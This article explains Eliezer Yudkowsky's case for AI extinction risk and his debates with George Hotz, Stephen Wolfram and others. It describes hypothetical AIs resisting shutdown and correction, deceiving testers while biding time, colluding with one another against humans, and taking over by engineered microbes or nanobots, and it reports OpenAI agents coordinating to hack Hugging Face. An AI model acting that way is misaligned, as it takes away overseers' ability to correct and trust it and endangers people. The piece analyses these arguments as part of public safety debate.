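# Eliezer Yudkowsky's public debates with skeptics of AI doom: George Hotz, Stephen Wolfram and others

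## What does Yudkowsky argue, and whom has he debated?

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Harvard Law School, announcing *A Conversation with Nate Soares* (2026), summarized the book's thesis as "If anyone builds superintelligent AI, everyone on Earth will die." Superintelligence, or ASI, means AI that substantially surpasses humans at all mental tasks. The thesis is not about today's chatbots. Yudkowsky said in 2023 that the ChatGPT of that time was unlikely to kill everyone, and that engineers would keep making AI more capable for as long as that remained true.

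Around the turn of the century, Yudkowsky was an evangelist for superintelligence on a futurist mailing list, but he later reversed his position completely, according to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026). His opponents now treat him as the person to answer. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that people worried about AI have no standard argument to respond to, but identify Yudkowsky as the "central figure" among them.

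### The case in four claims

There is, in fact, a fairly standard written version of the argument. MIRI's *The Problem* is an essay that Rob Bensinger wrote with Mitchell Howe, and that Yudkowsky and Soares reviewed. MIRI put it on its own site in February 2025 and on the forum LessWrong that August. It rests on four claims:

1. AI does not stop at the human level.
2. A superintelligence will very likely pursue goals.
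3. Those goals will very likely be the wrong ones.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals is lethal.

MIRI sees no sign that the human brain is the upper limit of intelligence, so it doesn't expect AI to stop there. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Evolution could not enlarge the brain much further without widening the birth canal, which interferes with walking, but a company that wants ten times the computing power can often connect ten times as many chips. MIRI also cites the record in games, where Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero went in three days from knowing nothing to beating every human, without seeing any human games.

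Another advantage of software is that both programmers and other software can rewrite it. An AI that is good at AI research could help make a better AI, which would be even better at the research. The mathematician I. J. Good called this loop an intelligence explosion. "Foom" is slang for a very fast one, in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence before anyone has much time to react.

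MIRI oversells how quickly AI surpasses people. *The Problem* says roughly that AI vastly outstrips people at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. When a critic on LessWrong asked for a citation, a sympathetic commenter supplied dates that mostly supported the critic. Chess programs comparable to human players existed in the mid-1960s and took about forty years to become seriously superhuman. Go programs took about eight, counting from 2009. Machines did surpass people in both games, which is all the no-ceiling claim requires, but not always quickly.

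Some of Yudkowsky's opponents say the claim about goals is anthropomorphism. To avoid that charge, MIRI defines goal-oriented behavior as persistently changing the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome, which a system can do even if it has no feelings or desires. Stockfish, the leading chess program, has no feelings about chess, but it steers toward checkmate and finds another plan if an opponent blocks one. MIRI argues that any long, difficult project in a world full of surprises requires both skill at getting around obstacles and a disposition to keep going. Companies want AI that can finish such projects and will pay for it, so they will train for both, whether or not they think of this as giving the AI goals.

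This is a problem whatever the goals are. If a system is working toward some outcome, switching it off or rewriting its goal makes that outcome less likely, while more money, computing power and influence make nearly any outcome more likely. A capable enough system therefore has reasons to avoid shutdown, resist correction and gather resources. This is usually called instrumental convergence, because very different goals give reasons to seek the same means. The system doesn't need to be hostile to act this way, just as the chess engine Stockfish doesn't need to be hostile to take its opponent's pieces.

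The argument is strong for a system that already has one stable, long-range aim, but weaker for one that works persistently on whatever task it is given and then stops. The example of Stockfish does not settle which of these a superintelligence would resemble.

Yudkowsky bases his argument that a highly intelligent AI could have bad goals on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence. A brilliant mind could devote itself to making paperclips, although people often assume that a sufficiently intelligent being would work out what is right and do it. The thesis only concerns which minds are possible. MIRI bases its argument about which minds AI companies are likely to produce on how those companies train AI.

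Developers train an AI by running an algorithm that adjusts an enormous collection of numbers until the outputs score well, rather than by writing goals into it. Yudkowsky describes AIs as "grown more than built". The scores measure behavior, and many different inner workings can produce the same good behavior during training. Alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the aims its makers intend, therefore has two parts. Outer alignment is picking the right goal to train for. Inner alignment is getting the system to adopt that goal, or any chosen goal. MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic problem and thinks nobody is close to solving it.

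The main evidence is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors on a single very simple target, passing on their genes. It produced creatures that like sugar and fat, because those tastes used to lead them to nourishing food. Once the creatures were clever enough to invent junk food, the tastes no longer reliably served the target. MIRI expects AI training to instill similar stand-ins for the intended goal, which will hold up until the system becomes capable enough to satisfy them in a way nobody foresaw. One objection is that developers can inspect and retrain a model thousands of times with a purpose in mind, while evolution had no purpose and involved no inspection. MIRI grants that deep learning is much less random than natural selection, but thinks the important similarity is that both find simple solutions that barely work and build on top of them.

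Two further reasons concern testing. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known method for making chatbots behave, rewards the answers that human raters prefer, so it fails once raters can no longer understand what the AI is proposing. A friendly AI and one that is biding its time would also pass the same tests. MIRI compares this to judging whether someone can be trusted with power by watching them play a board game when they know they are being watched. The essay's last reason is about people. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on aligning superintelligence and admitted that current techniques would not scale to superintelligence. It disbanded the team ten months later.

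The remaining claim is that an ASI would kill people, which requires both a motive and the means. The motive follows from instrumental convergence. People use air, water, sunlight and land that would serve almost any other project, and they might build a second superintelligence to compete with the first. Even an ASI that saw no threat in humanity might cover the planet in machinery and make it too hot to live on. It could do all this without hating people, and MIRI compares it to the way builders treat the crabgrass on a construction site.

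As for means, MIRI asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and think ten thousand times faster than normal, doing roughly two hundred years of thinking each week. MIRI concedes that technology takes more than thought, since thinking faster doesn't make an experiment run faster. It answers that such fast thinkers would plan the way designers of space probes do, for years, because each test is expensive. They would also favor tiny machines or engineered microbes, which can run experiments and multiply quickly.

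Some economists' reasoning suggests that an ASI might find people worth keeping. By the principle of comparative advantage, even a party that is better at everything gains from trading with a weaker one. MIRI replies that horses were worth trading with, in a sense, until the car arrived, and then people turned the surplus horses into glue. Trade protects the weaker side only while the stronger side gains more from it than from seizing what the weaker side has.

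Based on these four claims together, MIRI's research leadership puts its p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe on the scale of extinction, at more than 90 percent unless governments intervene aggressively. Yudkowsky dislikes the phrase "AI risk". MIRI (2025) reports him saying that if an asteroid were heading straight for Earth, nobody would call it "asteroid risk". He proposes an international treaty that would confine advanced AI chips to licensed, monitored data centers, with signatories ready to bomb a data center that breaks the rules.

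### How much depends on speed

Most of Yudkowsky's case works without foom, or very rapid AI self-improvement, though it has been part of his case for so long that people sometimes treat it as the whole. AI can pass the human level slowly. However long that takes, long projects still require persistence, and training still shapes behavior more directly than goals. To be lethal, an artificial superintelligence must be far more capable than everything that might resist it, and foom is one way that could happen.

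The speed of AI progress matters most to the argument that humanity gets only one try. MIRI argues that many of the problems of superintelligence will not show up in weaker systems, so developers will have to solve them without practice, and a failure will leave nobody around to learn from it. Critics in the discussion of *The Problem*, among them Buck Shlegeris of the safety group Redwood Research, objected that this overlooks what may be the most important period, the few years that might pass between AIs about as good as human experts and anything wildly superhuman. In that time, everyone would see what was coming, and researchers could study those AIs for signs of treachery, put them to work on alignment, and use them to guard against their successors. One critic estimated that a three-year window would cut the chance of an AI takeover to about a third of what it would otherwise be. One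 of the critics still put the chance of takeover at around 35 percent.

The answer, apparently from Yudkowsky himself, was an analogy about dragons. Someone raising a dragon in a city can learn a great deal from it while it is small. Eventually it is big enough to burn the city down, and then every lesson from the small dragon has to carry over correctly the first time, whether the dragon took a day or a decade to grow. In his rough example, two dozen things change between the stage where mistakes are visible and the stage where they kill. Careful observers spot early versions of twelve and imagine six more in advance, which leaves six they did not foresee.

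The critics had a decent reply, which was that every test differs somehow from the real thing, yet a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The argument therefore needs evidence that the difference between AIs that cannot take over and AIs that can would make safety methods fail. It obviously would if an AI were already plotting against its makers, because the AI would wait for its chance. But if methods that prevent plotting have worked at every stage so far, it is much less obvious that they would fail at the moment takeover becomes possible. The dragon argument shows that slow progress cannot remove the danger, but it does not justify a probability of 90 percent.

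### The debates

Yudkowsky's 2008 exchange about foom with the economist Robin Hanson was the forerunner of the recorded debates. In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, the podcaster Liron Shapira says Hanson's p(doom) is still under 1 percent.

The later debates vary widely in format. In August 2023 Yudkowsky debated George Hotz, an engineer first known for unlocking the iPhone. Glasp's *What Are the Risks of AI Superintelligence According to Hotz and Yudkowsky?* (2023) suggests that Hotz mainly argued against foom. Writing the next day as geohot (2023), in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hotz instead said the crux, the disagreement that would change someone's conclusion if settled the other way, was whether future AIs will look like formal systems or like inscrutable matrices.

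That same year, the podcaster Coleman Hughes hosted a roundtable with Yudkowsky, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson published the transcript as *Will AI Destroy Us?* Yudkowsky's conversation with Stephen Wolfram, the scientist behind the software Mathematica, is by far the longest, at more than four hours. Machine Learning Street Talk published it as *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024).

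In January 2026 Yudkowsky joined three transhumanists, people who favor using technology to extend human life and abilities, on an unmoderated panel held by the Human+ AI Project. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026) has the fullest summary of it. In May 2026 an anonymous man paid $10,000 to debate Yudkowsky. Shapira (2026), in *Who Paid $10,000 to Debate Yudkowsky?*, explained that Yudkowsky wanted challengers to have a way to prove they were serious.

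| Date | Host | Length | Opponent | What the opponent mainly attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Coleman Hughes | – | Gary Marcus | That extinction is the default outcome |
| | | | Scott Aaronson | That ordinary step-by-step research will come too late |
| 15 August 2023 | Dwarkesh Patel | 90 min | George Hotz | Foom |
| 11 November 2024 | Machine Learning Street Talk | 4 h 18 min | Stephen Wolfram | That AI systems have goals in the sense the case requires |
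| 9 January 2026 | Humanity+ | 1 h 10 min | Max More | That AIs with different origins would all turn on people |
| | | | Anders Sandberg | That layers of imperfect safeguards cannot be enough |
| | | | Natasha Vita-More | That safety means control, with no give and take |
| May 2026 (recording set for the 4th) | Liron Shapira | – | "47F", an anonymous AI director | Yudkowsky's rhetoric and confidence more than any of the four claims |

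"Skeptic" is a loose word for these people, who all doubt Yudkowsky's conclusion but for different reasons. Marcus told Hughes that machines will eventually outsmart people, perhaps in ten years or perhaps in a thousand, but he thought it would be very hard to kill every human, including those in Antarctica. Aaronson called himself agnostic about what an advanced AI would want. More thinks that holding AI back would also cause deaths, because everyone alive is dying of old age and AI might cure it. Outside the debates, the blogger behind Bayesian Investor agrees wholeheartedly with MIRI that there is no ceiling at the human level, but disagrees about how hard alignment is.

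A skeptic has to refute only one of the four claims. For the probability that all four are true to exceed 90 percent, each claim, given the ones before it, has to be about 97 percent likely on average. If each is 90 percent likely, the joint probability is about 66 percent, which is horrifying but is a different position from Yudkowsky's. MIRI defends its confidence by arguing that people can be unsure of the details and still be nearly sure of the outcome, just as they can be nearly sure a lottery ticket will lose without knowing which ticket they will draw. That is a fair point about lethality if most of the goals an ASI could have are incompatible with human life. It gives weaker support to the claim about training, because developers do not draw an AI's goals at random.

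## What did George Hotz argue in 2023, and how did Yudkowsky answer?

Hotz began by accepting that AI could improve itself. He also accepted the orthogonality thesis, and so agreed that a brilliant AI could have terrible goals. He rejected one version of foom, in which an AI on a server farm kills everyone with diamond nanobots, self-copying machines too small to see. Hotz called that an extraordinary claim and asked for extraordinary evidence.

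Hotz was an odd choice to argue the optimist's side. USENIX's *George Hotz*, a speaker biography from 2016, calls AI the last problem humanity will ever have to solve and adds that Hotz "thinks we have about 19 years left on this planet." In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for George Hotz*, from 2023, Fridman asked him how the human species might end. Hotz answered that it would be through wireheading, by which he meant people amusing themselves to death. He told Yudkowsky much the same thing, saying his real worry was that AI would give people everything they had ever wanted.

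### Does the speed matter?

Yudkowsky replied that his argument didn't depend on the server farm. He said people are in danger once AI is far enough ahead of them, even if it gets there slowly. He asked Hotz how big a lead would be enough, and Hotz asked when this was supposed to happen. They repeated this exchange several times. Hotz said you need the date to know when to shut AI down, and that politicians would reasonably want to know whether the problem was one year away or a thousand. Yudkowsky said the endpoint is much easier to predict than the date, and that nobody will know when superintelligence is about to arrive.

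Both of them could be right. Slow progress gives people time to act but doesn't remove the danger, and the date matters even though nobody can predict it. *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a viewer's review, agrees with Hotz that timelines are important but accuses him of treating ignorance about them as a reason to expect many decades. When Hotz said that more time would let researchers solve alignment, Yudkowsky laughed and said he had seen the people working on it, which isn't much of an argument. The critics of MIRI's *The Problem* later made Hotz's case better than he did by explaining what researchers would do with the extra years.

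The next day, writing as geohot, Hotz estimated that all the world's machines could do 2 zettaflops (2 × 10²¹ calculations a second) and that all human brains together could do 160,000. The world was adding about 0.5 zettaflops of computing power a year, so he assumed the total would double every four years. At that rate, matching human brains would take a little over 16 doublings, or about 65 years.

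The four years now looks far too short. In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimated that new AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months. At that pace 16 doublings take about 12 years. But that estimate covers the capacity companies sell each quarter, while Hotz was counting the installed total. The total grows more slowly at first, but if sales keep growing exponentially, it soon grows about as fast as they do, because recent purchases make up most of it. If we start with Hotz's figures of 2 zettaflops installed and 0.5 added a year, and yearly production grows 2.5-fold each year, the total passes 160,000 zettaflops in about 14 years.

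The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* covers a direct estimate of the total from January 2026, measured in units of Nvidia's H100 chip. An H100 does roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second at the precision common in AI, so 15 million of them come to about 15 zettaflops. That is more than seven times Hotz's estimate for all the machines on Earth, made less than two and a half years earlier.

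Hotz could fairly reply that this can't go on. According to The Decoder, those chips need over 10 gigawatts. Reaching 160,000 zettaflops with equally efficient chips would take around 100,000 gigawatts, about five times humanity's current total energy use, so most of the remaining doublings would have to come from more efficient chips. His figure for people is also uncertain. It implies 20 petaflops per brain, which some viewers thought was ten or a hundred times too high. Each tenfold reduction would remove about 3.3 doublings, or 13 years at Hotz's pace and two and a half at the faster one.

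A bigger problem is that the crossover doesn't mark when people would lose. Yudkowsky told Hotz that adding up human brains is misleading because people combine their thinking so badly. They argued about a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, beat thousands of people who voted on their moves over the internet. Hotz said the crowd would have won easily with more practice. Yudkowsky said that no group of humans, however much they practiced, could beat Stockfish 15. Hotz also suggested that companies and governments are already superintelligences, because they do things no individual can. Yudkowsky replied that individuals can often spot mistakes made by companies and governments, but nobody can spot Stockfish's mistakes.

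### Would the AIs fight each other?

Yudkowsky compared people to planets. Some AIs would be moons, weak enough to be of help, but others would be suns, and no number of planets and moons outweighs a sun. Hotz asked why the suns would all be on the same side, and why AIs wouldn't fight wars against each other as humans do. Yudkowsky answered that sufficiently smart minds never fight unless the fight ends in extermination, because otherwise they would coordinate to avoid it.

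This took them to the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game played once in which each side gains by betraying the other. These are the payoffs that Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses, with A's listed first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets one point more by defecting, and the same is true for B. So both defect and get 1 point each, though they would get 2 each by cooperating. Hotz, writing as geohot, said he was 99 percent sure that two complex systems in the real world, with limited time, could not avoid this outcome. If he is right, superintelligences can't form a reliable alliance against humanity.

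Yudkowsky had co-written a paper on how to escape the prisoner's dilemma. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) treats each player as a program that can read the other's source code before choosing. Game theorists already knew one solution, a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. It is safe, but two such programs defect against each other if someone adds a comment to the code of one. Having each program simulate the other doesn't work either, because A simulates B simulating A, and so on forever.

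Their alternative, FairBot, looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the rules of proof are sound, no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although it seems that both must defect, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and all of them got it wrong at first, as he had.

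They cooperate, because of a theorem in logic that Martin Löb proved in the 1950s. Suppose a formal system can prove the sentence "if P is provable, then P is true." Löb's theorem says that the system can then prove P itself. Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1. The proof goes like this:

1. By the programs' own code, if A is provable then B is true, and if B is provable then A is true.
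2. So if A and B are both provable, both are true.
3. Anyone who can prove "A and B" can prove each half.
4. So if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable. Each program finds the proof and cooperates.

The two programs don't need to share any code. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate, as do some that use different systems of logic. But the details of the rule matter. If each program instead cooperated unless it found a proof that the other would defect, the same reasoning would lead both to defect.

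*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the proof to show that two FairBots are also in equilibrium, meaning neither player can do better by switching programs. A player who switches to a program that defects gets 1 instead of 2, because the other FairBot no longer finds its proof.

FairBot's weakness is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could exploit that program. Barasz and colleagues prefer a version called PrudentBot, which also checks that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and exploits anyone who cooperates unconditionally. People can't give a superintelligence a readable copy of their decision-making or check its proofs unaided, so Yudkowsky's expectation that AIs would make deals with each other and leave people out has at least some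 logic.

#### Hotz's objections

Hotz knew about this work, and most of his objections to it were good. The weakest was the one about limited time, which Critch had answered seven years earlier. Critch gave each program a budget, so that it searches only for proofs up to a certain number of characters, and proved a version of Löb's theorem that holds under that limit. Two FairBots with different code and different budgets cooperate as long as both budgets are large enough and each allows for the length of the other program's code. But the budgets may have to be very large. Critch illustrates the puzzle with a budget of 10¹⁰⁰ characters, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A program that tried every possible text would not get past those a few hundred characters long, so a practical FairBot would have to search selectively.

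Hotz's better objection was that the theorem covers programs designed to act on proofs, whereas he expected AIs to remain huge, inscrutable neural networks. Proving that such a network will keep a promise is much harder than proving it of ten lines of code. He added that his source code is the last thing he would hand over in a negotiation.

Some of Yudkowsky's defenders suggested a way around both problems. Each AI could write a short, readable program to bargain on its behalf, and only those programs would inspect each other, so the AIs themselves could stay secretive and inscrutable. But each side would still have to believe that the other will honor whatever its program agrees to, and that the code on show is the code that is running. An AI that meant to cheat could write a program that bargains sincerely, then break the agreement. Tamper-proof hardware might help, or the rivals might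 jointly build a new AI to enforce the deal. Hotz said that this kind of cooperation would require the AIs to solve alignment. Yudkowsky replied that of course a superintelligence could solve alignment, and that superintelligences would have every reason to look for a way to cooperate. Perhaps they would find one, but he didn't give Hotz a mechanism.

Hotz's conclusion that everything will defect on everything forever is much too strong. The one-shot game leaves out reputation, repeated dealings and punishment, which let people cooperate without reading each other's source code. *Some thoughts* makes the related point that AIs could negotiate far better than humans even if they never managed an unbreakable pact.

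There is now some evidence from real systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that OpenAI's agents had coordinated with one another in hacking the AI company Hugging Face. This counts against any claim that AIs built from inscrutable matrices can't work together. But Shivam (2026), in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, attributes the hack to one of OpenAI's internal models, so the agents were apparently copies, which can coordinate more easily than rivals. Copies come from the same training and will often want the same thing, so they often won't be in a prisoner's dilemma at all. Even when they are, each can expect the other to reason as it does. Two rival superintelligences from different companies would have neither advantage. But Yudkowsky's argument may not require rivals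 to cooperate, since a million copies of one model could be a large enough side on their own.

#### Would it help if they fought?

Even if Hotz is right that the AIs would fight each other, it's hard to see why that would be good for people. A superintelligence at war would need energy, factories and land even more urgently than one at peace, and *Some thoughts* points out that AIs that refuse to cooperate with each other aren't necessarily friendly to humans. Yudkowsky compared the hope of playing superintelligences off against each other to a perpetual motion machine. An inventor can add gears until nobody can find the flaw, but the machine still won't create energy. Similarly, if none of the AIs wants people to flourish, no arrangement of them will make that happen. The analogy is too strong, because weaker parties do sometimes survive between stronger ones, but Hotz still has to explain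 what would make the arrangement last.

Hotz answered that he would fight back, with AI of his own and other humans beside him, and that AIs would go after easier targets first, such as Jupiter. The moderator, Dwarkesh Patel, asked why they wouldn't come back for him once they had finished with the rest of the solar system. Hotz guessed that this would take about a thousand years and said it was a problem for future generations.

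Yudkowsky objected that exponential growth doesn't work that way, and Hotz's own figures support him. Everything humans have ever built weighs about 10¹⁵ kilograms. Mercury, Mars, the Moon, the asteroids and Jupiter's moons weigh about 1.4 × 10²⁴. Growing from the first figure to the second takes about 30 doublings, or roughly 700 years if industry doubles every 23 years, as the world economy does now. But in the geohot post, Hotz looks forward to an economy that doubles every two years, which he calls "awesome." At that rate, 30 doublings take 60 years, so some of those future generations are already alive.

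### Nanobots, Lean and the brain's electricity bill

Hotz's remaining argument was that intelligence has limits, because some problems are hard for everyone. Designing a nanobot, he argued, means searching an immense number of possible structures for one that works. Yudkowsky kept asking why a superintelligence couldn't do it, Hotz kept answering that you just can't, and they made no progress. In his geohot post, Hotz compared the problem to cracking AES, a standard method of encryption. He argued that since everyone accepts that a superintelligence won't crack AES keys, they should also accept that it won't design diamond nanobots at the first attempt.

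The comparison is weaker than it looks, because cryptographers designed AES to leave an attacker no clues and chemistry wasn't designed that way. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, made enormous progress on a problem that also looks hopeless if you imagine trying every shape. Hotz said that AlphaFold had learned from experimental data and hadn't reasoned from first principles. Yudkowsky replied that it had used only old data, with no new experiments. That's true, but predicting the shape of a natural protein is a long way from designing a new kind of machine that works the first time. Yudkowsky also pointed to bacteria as proof that tiny self-copying machines can exist. This answers the charge that such machines are a pipe dream, but it doesn't show how hard they are to design. He added that his conclusion didn't depend on nanobots, and that he sometimes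 left them out because they made people stop listening.

They disagreed more concretely about the brain's energy efficiency. Hotz said that the brain runs close to the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information, so machines have little room to improve on it. Yudkowsky said that the brain uses about a million times that minimum. At body temperature the limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so the brain's power of about 20 watts would be enough to erase nearly 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. By Hotz's figure, the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, which means it uses over 300,000 times the minimum energy if each operation erases one bit, and about 10,000 times if each erases thirty. Yudkowsky was much closer. Hotz was right that brains use less energy per operation than today's chips do, but this has little bearing on the danger, because a data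 center can draw hundreds of megawatts while a brain is limited to about 20 watts.

Hotz and Yudkowsky also disagreed about formal languages such as Lean, in which people can write mathematics and software so precisely that a computer can check every step. Yudkowsky thought advanced AIs might use such languages to write code with guaranteed properties. Hotz, under his handle geohot, replied that people avoid them because finding a program that works is harder in them than in ordinary languages, and that anyone who writes no bugs is working too slowly and will lose to a faster competitor. In 2026 AI systems wrote machine-checked proofs of major theorems in Lean, so the difficulty evidently did not put such proofs out of AI's reach.

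Hotz can still say that this was mathematics, where the statement to prove is exact and the checker responds at once. A Lean proof about numbers doesn't show that an AI can write an operating system that way and stay competitive, let alone prove that another AI is honest. But the AIs that wrote the proofs are neural networks. His choice between formal systems and inscrutable matrices therefore looks like a false one, since an inscrutable AI can still write something that its rivals can check.

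### What viewers made of it

Miessler (2023), in *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate*, thought Hotz had lost, mainly because it was hard to tell what he was arguing, and compared him to a sniper who keeps moving. Miessler found Yudkowsky's case "extremely compelling" but expected the first dangerous AIs to fail visibly, in attacks bad enough to make governments act while they still could. This is a better version of Hotz's argument about time, but it assumes that the early failures will be survivable and that governments will learn the right lesson from them.

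A blogger who published timestamped notes thought that the first half went well and the second half went badly. He thought Hotz believed that disproving any one step in a long chain of events would show that people were safe, and that Hotz had picked foom, which Yudkowsky had told him wasn't one of the steps. Hotz kept announcing that they agreed there would be no foom, and Yudkowsky kept replying that he didn't agree and that it made no difference. The blogger also criticized Yudkowsky for defending at length the claim that superintelligences would cooperate with each other and not with people. He thought the audience found this hard to believe, and he was right that the case for doom didn't need it, because several superintelligences in conflict with each other are enough for a catastrophe if none of them cares about people.

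Some viewers came away closer to Hotz's view. One had expected human-level AI within one to three years, but after watching expected it in closer to ten. Another agreed with Hotz overall but wished he had followed his individual points further. A third thought the prisoner's dilemma was the crux, and was surprised that so many people trusted the FairBot results when nobody had a practical way to check that the code an AI shows you is the code it is running.

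## What did Stephen Wolfram question in 2024, and how did Yudkowsky answer?

Unlike Hotz, Stephen Wolfram had no forecast of his own. He spent most of their four-hour discussion asking what Yudkowsky meant by words such as "want", "goal" and "smart", and checking whether he shared the intuitions behind them.

Wolfram hadn't previously treated AI as a special danger. In an interview with *Reason* magazine, covered in The Decoder's *GenAI is just advanced automation, not a panacea or an existential threat*, he described AI mainly as another step in automation. On another podcast he discussed whose ethics AIs should follow. He thought forbidding particular bad acts would always leave gaps, and wanted people to formalize ethics so exactly that they could choose principles by number, such as 23 and 25 but not 24. One reader of *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment*, a forum post about that podcast,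 replied that this covers only half of alignment, because someone still has to make the AI stick to the principles. Yudkowsky mostly worries about this second half.

### Can anyone predict what a superintelligence will do?

Within seven minutes, according to the contents list that Machine Learning Street Talk published, they had reached computational irreducibility. This is Wolfram's term for processes whose outcome nobody can find except by running them step by step. His best-known example is Rule 30, a cellular automaton, which is a row of black and white cells that a fixed rule turns into a new row, over and over. Each new cell depends on the three cells above it. It is black if the left one is black and the other two are white, or if the left one is white and at least one of the others is black. Otherwise it is white. Starting from a single black cell, the first six rows look like this:

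```
.....#.....
....###....
...##..#...
..##.####..
.##..#...#.
##.####.###
```

The rule is very simple, but the pattern soon looks random. In *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, a July 2026 essay, Wolfram counts it among the early surprises of his career, because the other simple rules he had tried all produced very regular patterns. He believes there is no real shortcut to finding, say, the color of the middle cell in the millionth row.

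If a superintelligence is as hard to predict as Rule 30, a confident prediction that it will kill everyone looks rash. Yudkowsky usually answers this kind of objection with a chess example. Someone playing Stockfish can't predict its move on turn 20, because anyone who could would play as well as it does, but they can still be nearly certain that they will lose.

Yudkowsky is right that an unpredictable path can have a predictable outcome, as Rule 30 shows. Both ends of its pattern move outward by one black cell at every step, so we know without running it that the pattern will be 2,000,001 cells wide after a million steps. Wolfram accepts the general point. He writes that every irreducible process contains "pockets" of predictability, and gives the example of a cellular automaton that always turns a block of cells into a block twice as long. The pattern is messy along the way, but its outer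 edge can only stay still or move inward, and the rule doesn't let the inside die out, so it has to settle at the right length.

In all these cases, though, people know a fact about the system that determines the outcome. They know Stockfish is built to win, and they have seen it win thousands of games. A superintelligence is by definition very skilled, so the chess reply does show that if it is steering toward a goal, it will probably get there, but not what that goal is. Anyone who uses the chess analogy to predict extinction has already assumed that the AI is our opponent, which Wolfram doubted.

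Irreducibility also limits the AI, which might have to run experiments as people do. Wolfram gives a good example from drug discovery in *Future of Science Technology QA LIVESTREAM May 19 2026 Transcript* (2026). A molecule can bind to the right target and still build up in the liver and poison the patient. He thinks such effects are very hard to predict because evolution assembled the body from pieces that are each arbitrarily hard to understand. This difficulty should slow down a plan that depends on engineered microbes, but it's less clear that it would stop one, since people regularly achieve things in biology by trial and error without being able to predict the details.

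Wolfram's favorite idea may help Yudkowsky more than it hurts him. In the same essay on bugs, Wolfram looks at tiny computer programs that seem to add one to any number. One of them gives the right answer for every number up to 62, but gives 72 for 63. Someone who had tested it on the first few dozen numbers would have been sure it worked. Wolfram says much the same of neural networks, because training puts together pieces of computation that meet the objective without anyone understanding how. He compares the networks to trained wild animals and doesn't think people can "be sure of anything" about them. That is close to MIRI's complaint that AIs are grown and that good behavior in tests proves little.

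But a surprising result isn't necessarily catastrophic. The program that outputs 72 has made a mistake, but it isn't skillfully pursuing a different number. Yudkowsky's argument depends on an AI that stays extremely competent while pursuing the wrong goal, and irreducibility gives no reason to expect that in particular. It does give reason to distrust both very high and very low estimates of p(doom).

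### Does an AI want anything?

About an hour and a half in, Wolfram and Yudkowsky turned to whether AIs have motives, and they then spent more than twenty minutes on two ways of explaining what a machine does. A mechanistic explanation of a chess move is a list of the operations the processor carried out. A purposive explanation is that the program moved its rook to protect its king. Both can be true of the same move. Wolfram worried that the purposive explanation is a story people add because it's how they talk about each other.

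Yudkowsky's answer is the one in MIRI's essay, that a system has a goal if it reliably steers events toward some outcome, regardless of what it feels. This definition is more than a choice of words, because knowing a system's goal sometimes lets people predict behavior that would be hopelessly difficult to predict from its mechanism. A ball rolling downhill could be said to "seek" the bottom, but it will stay in a small hollow if it rolls into one. The chess engine Stockfish would look for a way around an obstacle, and anyone who knows that it is trying to win can predict this without reading its code.

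*Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, a blog post with the fullest account of the conversation, reports that Wolfram eventually moved from the meaning of "wanting" to this more abstract idea of steering. The blogger thought Wolfram could have made that move much sooner. People can identify what steers the world toward certain states and ask whether they would like those states, even if they never learn what the AI experiences.

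Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence gave him a reason to resist Yudkowsky's argument. It holds that almost any system whose behavior isn't obviously simple performs computation as sophisticated as any other system's. The Trajectory's interview with him, *In a Sea of Complexity, Does a “Successor” Exist?*, extends this to weather and geological processes, whose computation may be as sophisticated as the human mind's. If that's what intelligence is, people have always lived among superior intelligences, and one more shouldn't be especially alarming. He told Yudkowsky that he had long been used to computers being smarter than he was, and that he thinks of the universe as smarter than he is too.

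The weather, however, isn't trying to do anything. Wolfram's *Future of Science Technology QA November 14 2025 Transcript* (2025) illustrates the difference with a thought experiment, although he used it to make another point. He imagines scrambling the weights of the neural network behind a modern AI, which are the numbers that training has adjusted. In his view, the scrambled network still computes just as richly as the original. But nobody would pay for it or need to fear it, because it no longer gets anything done. So AI is useful or dangerous because of something that training adds, which could reasonably be called "steering", and not because of the sophistication that Wolfram finds everywhere in nature.

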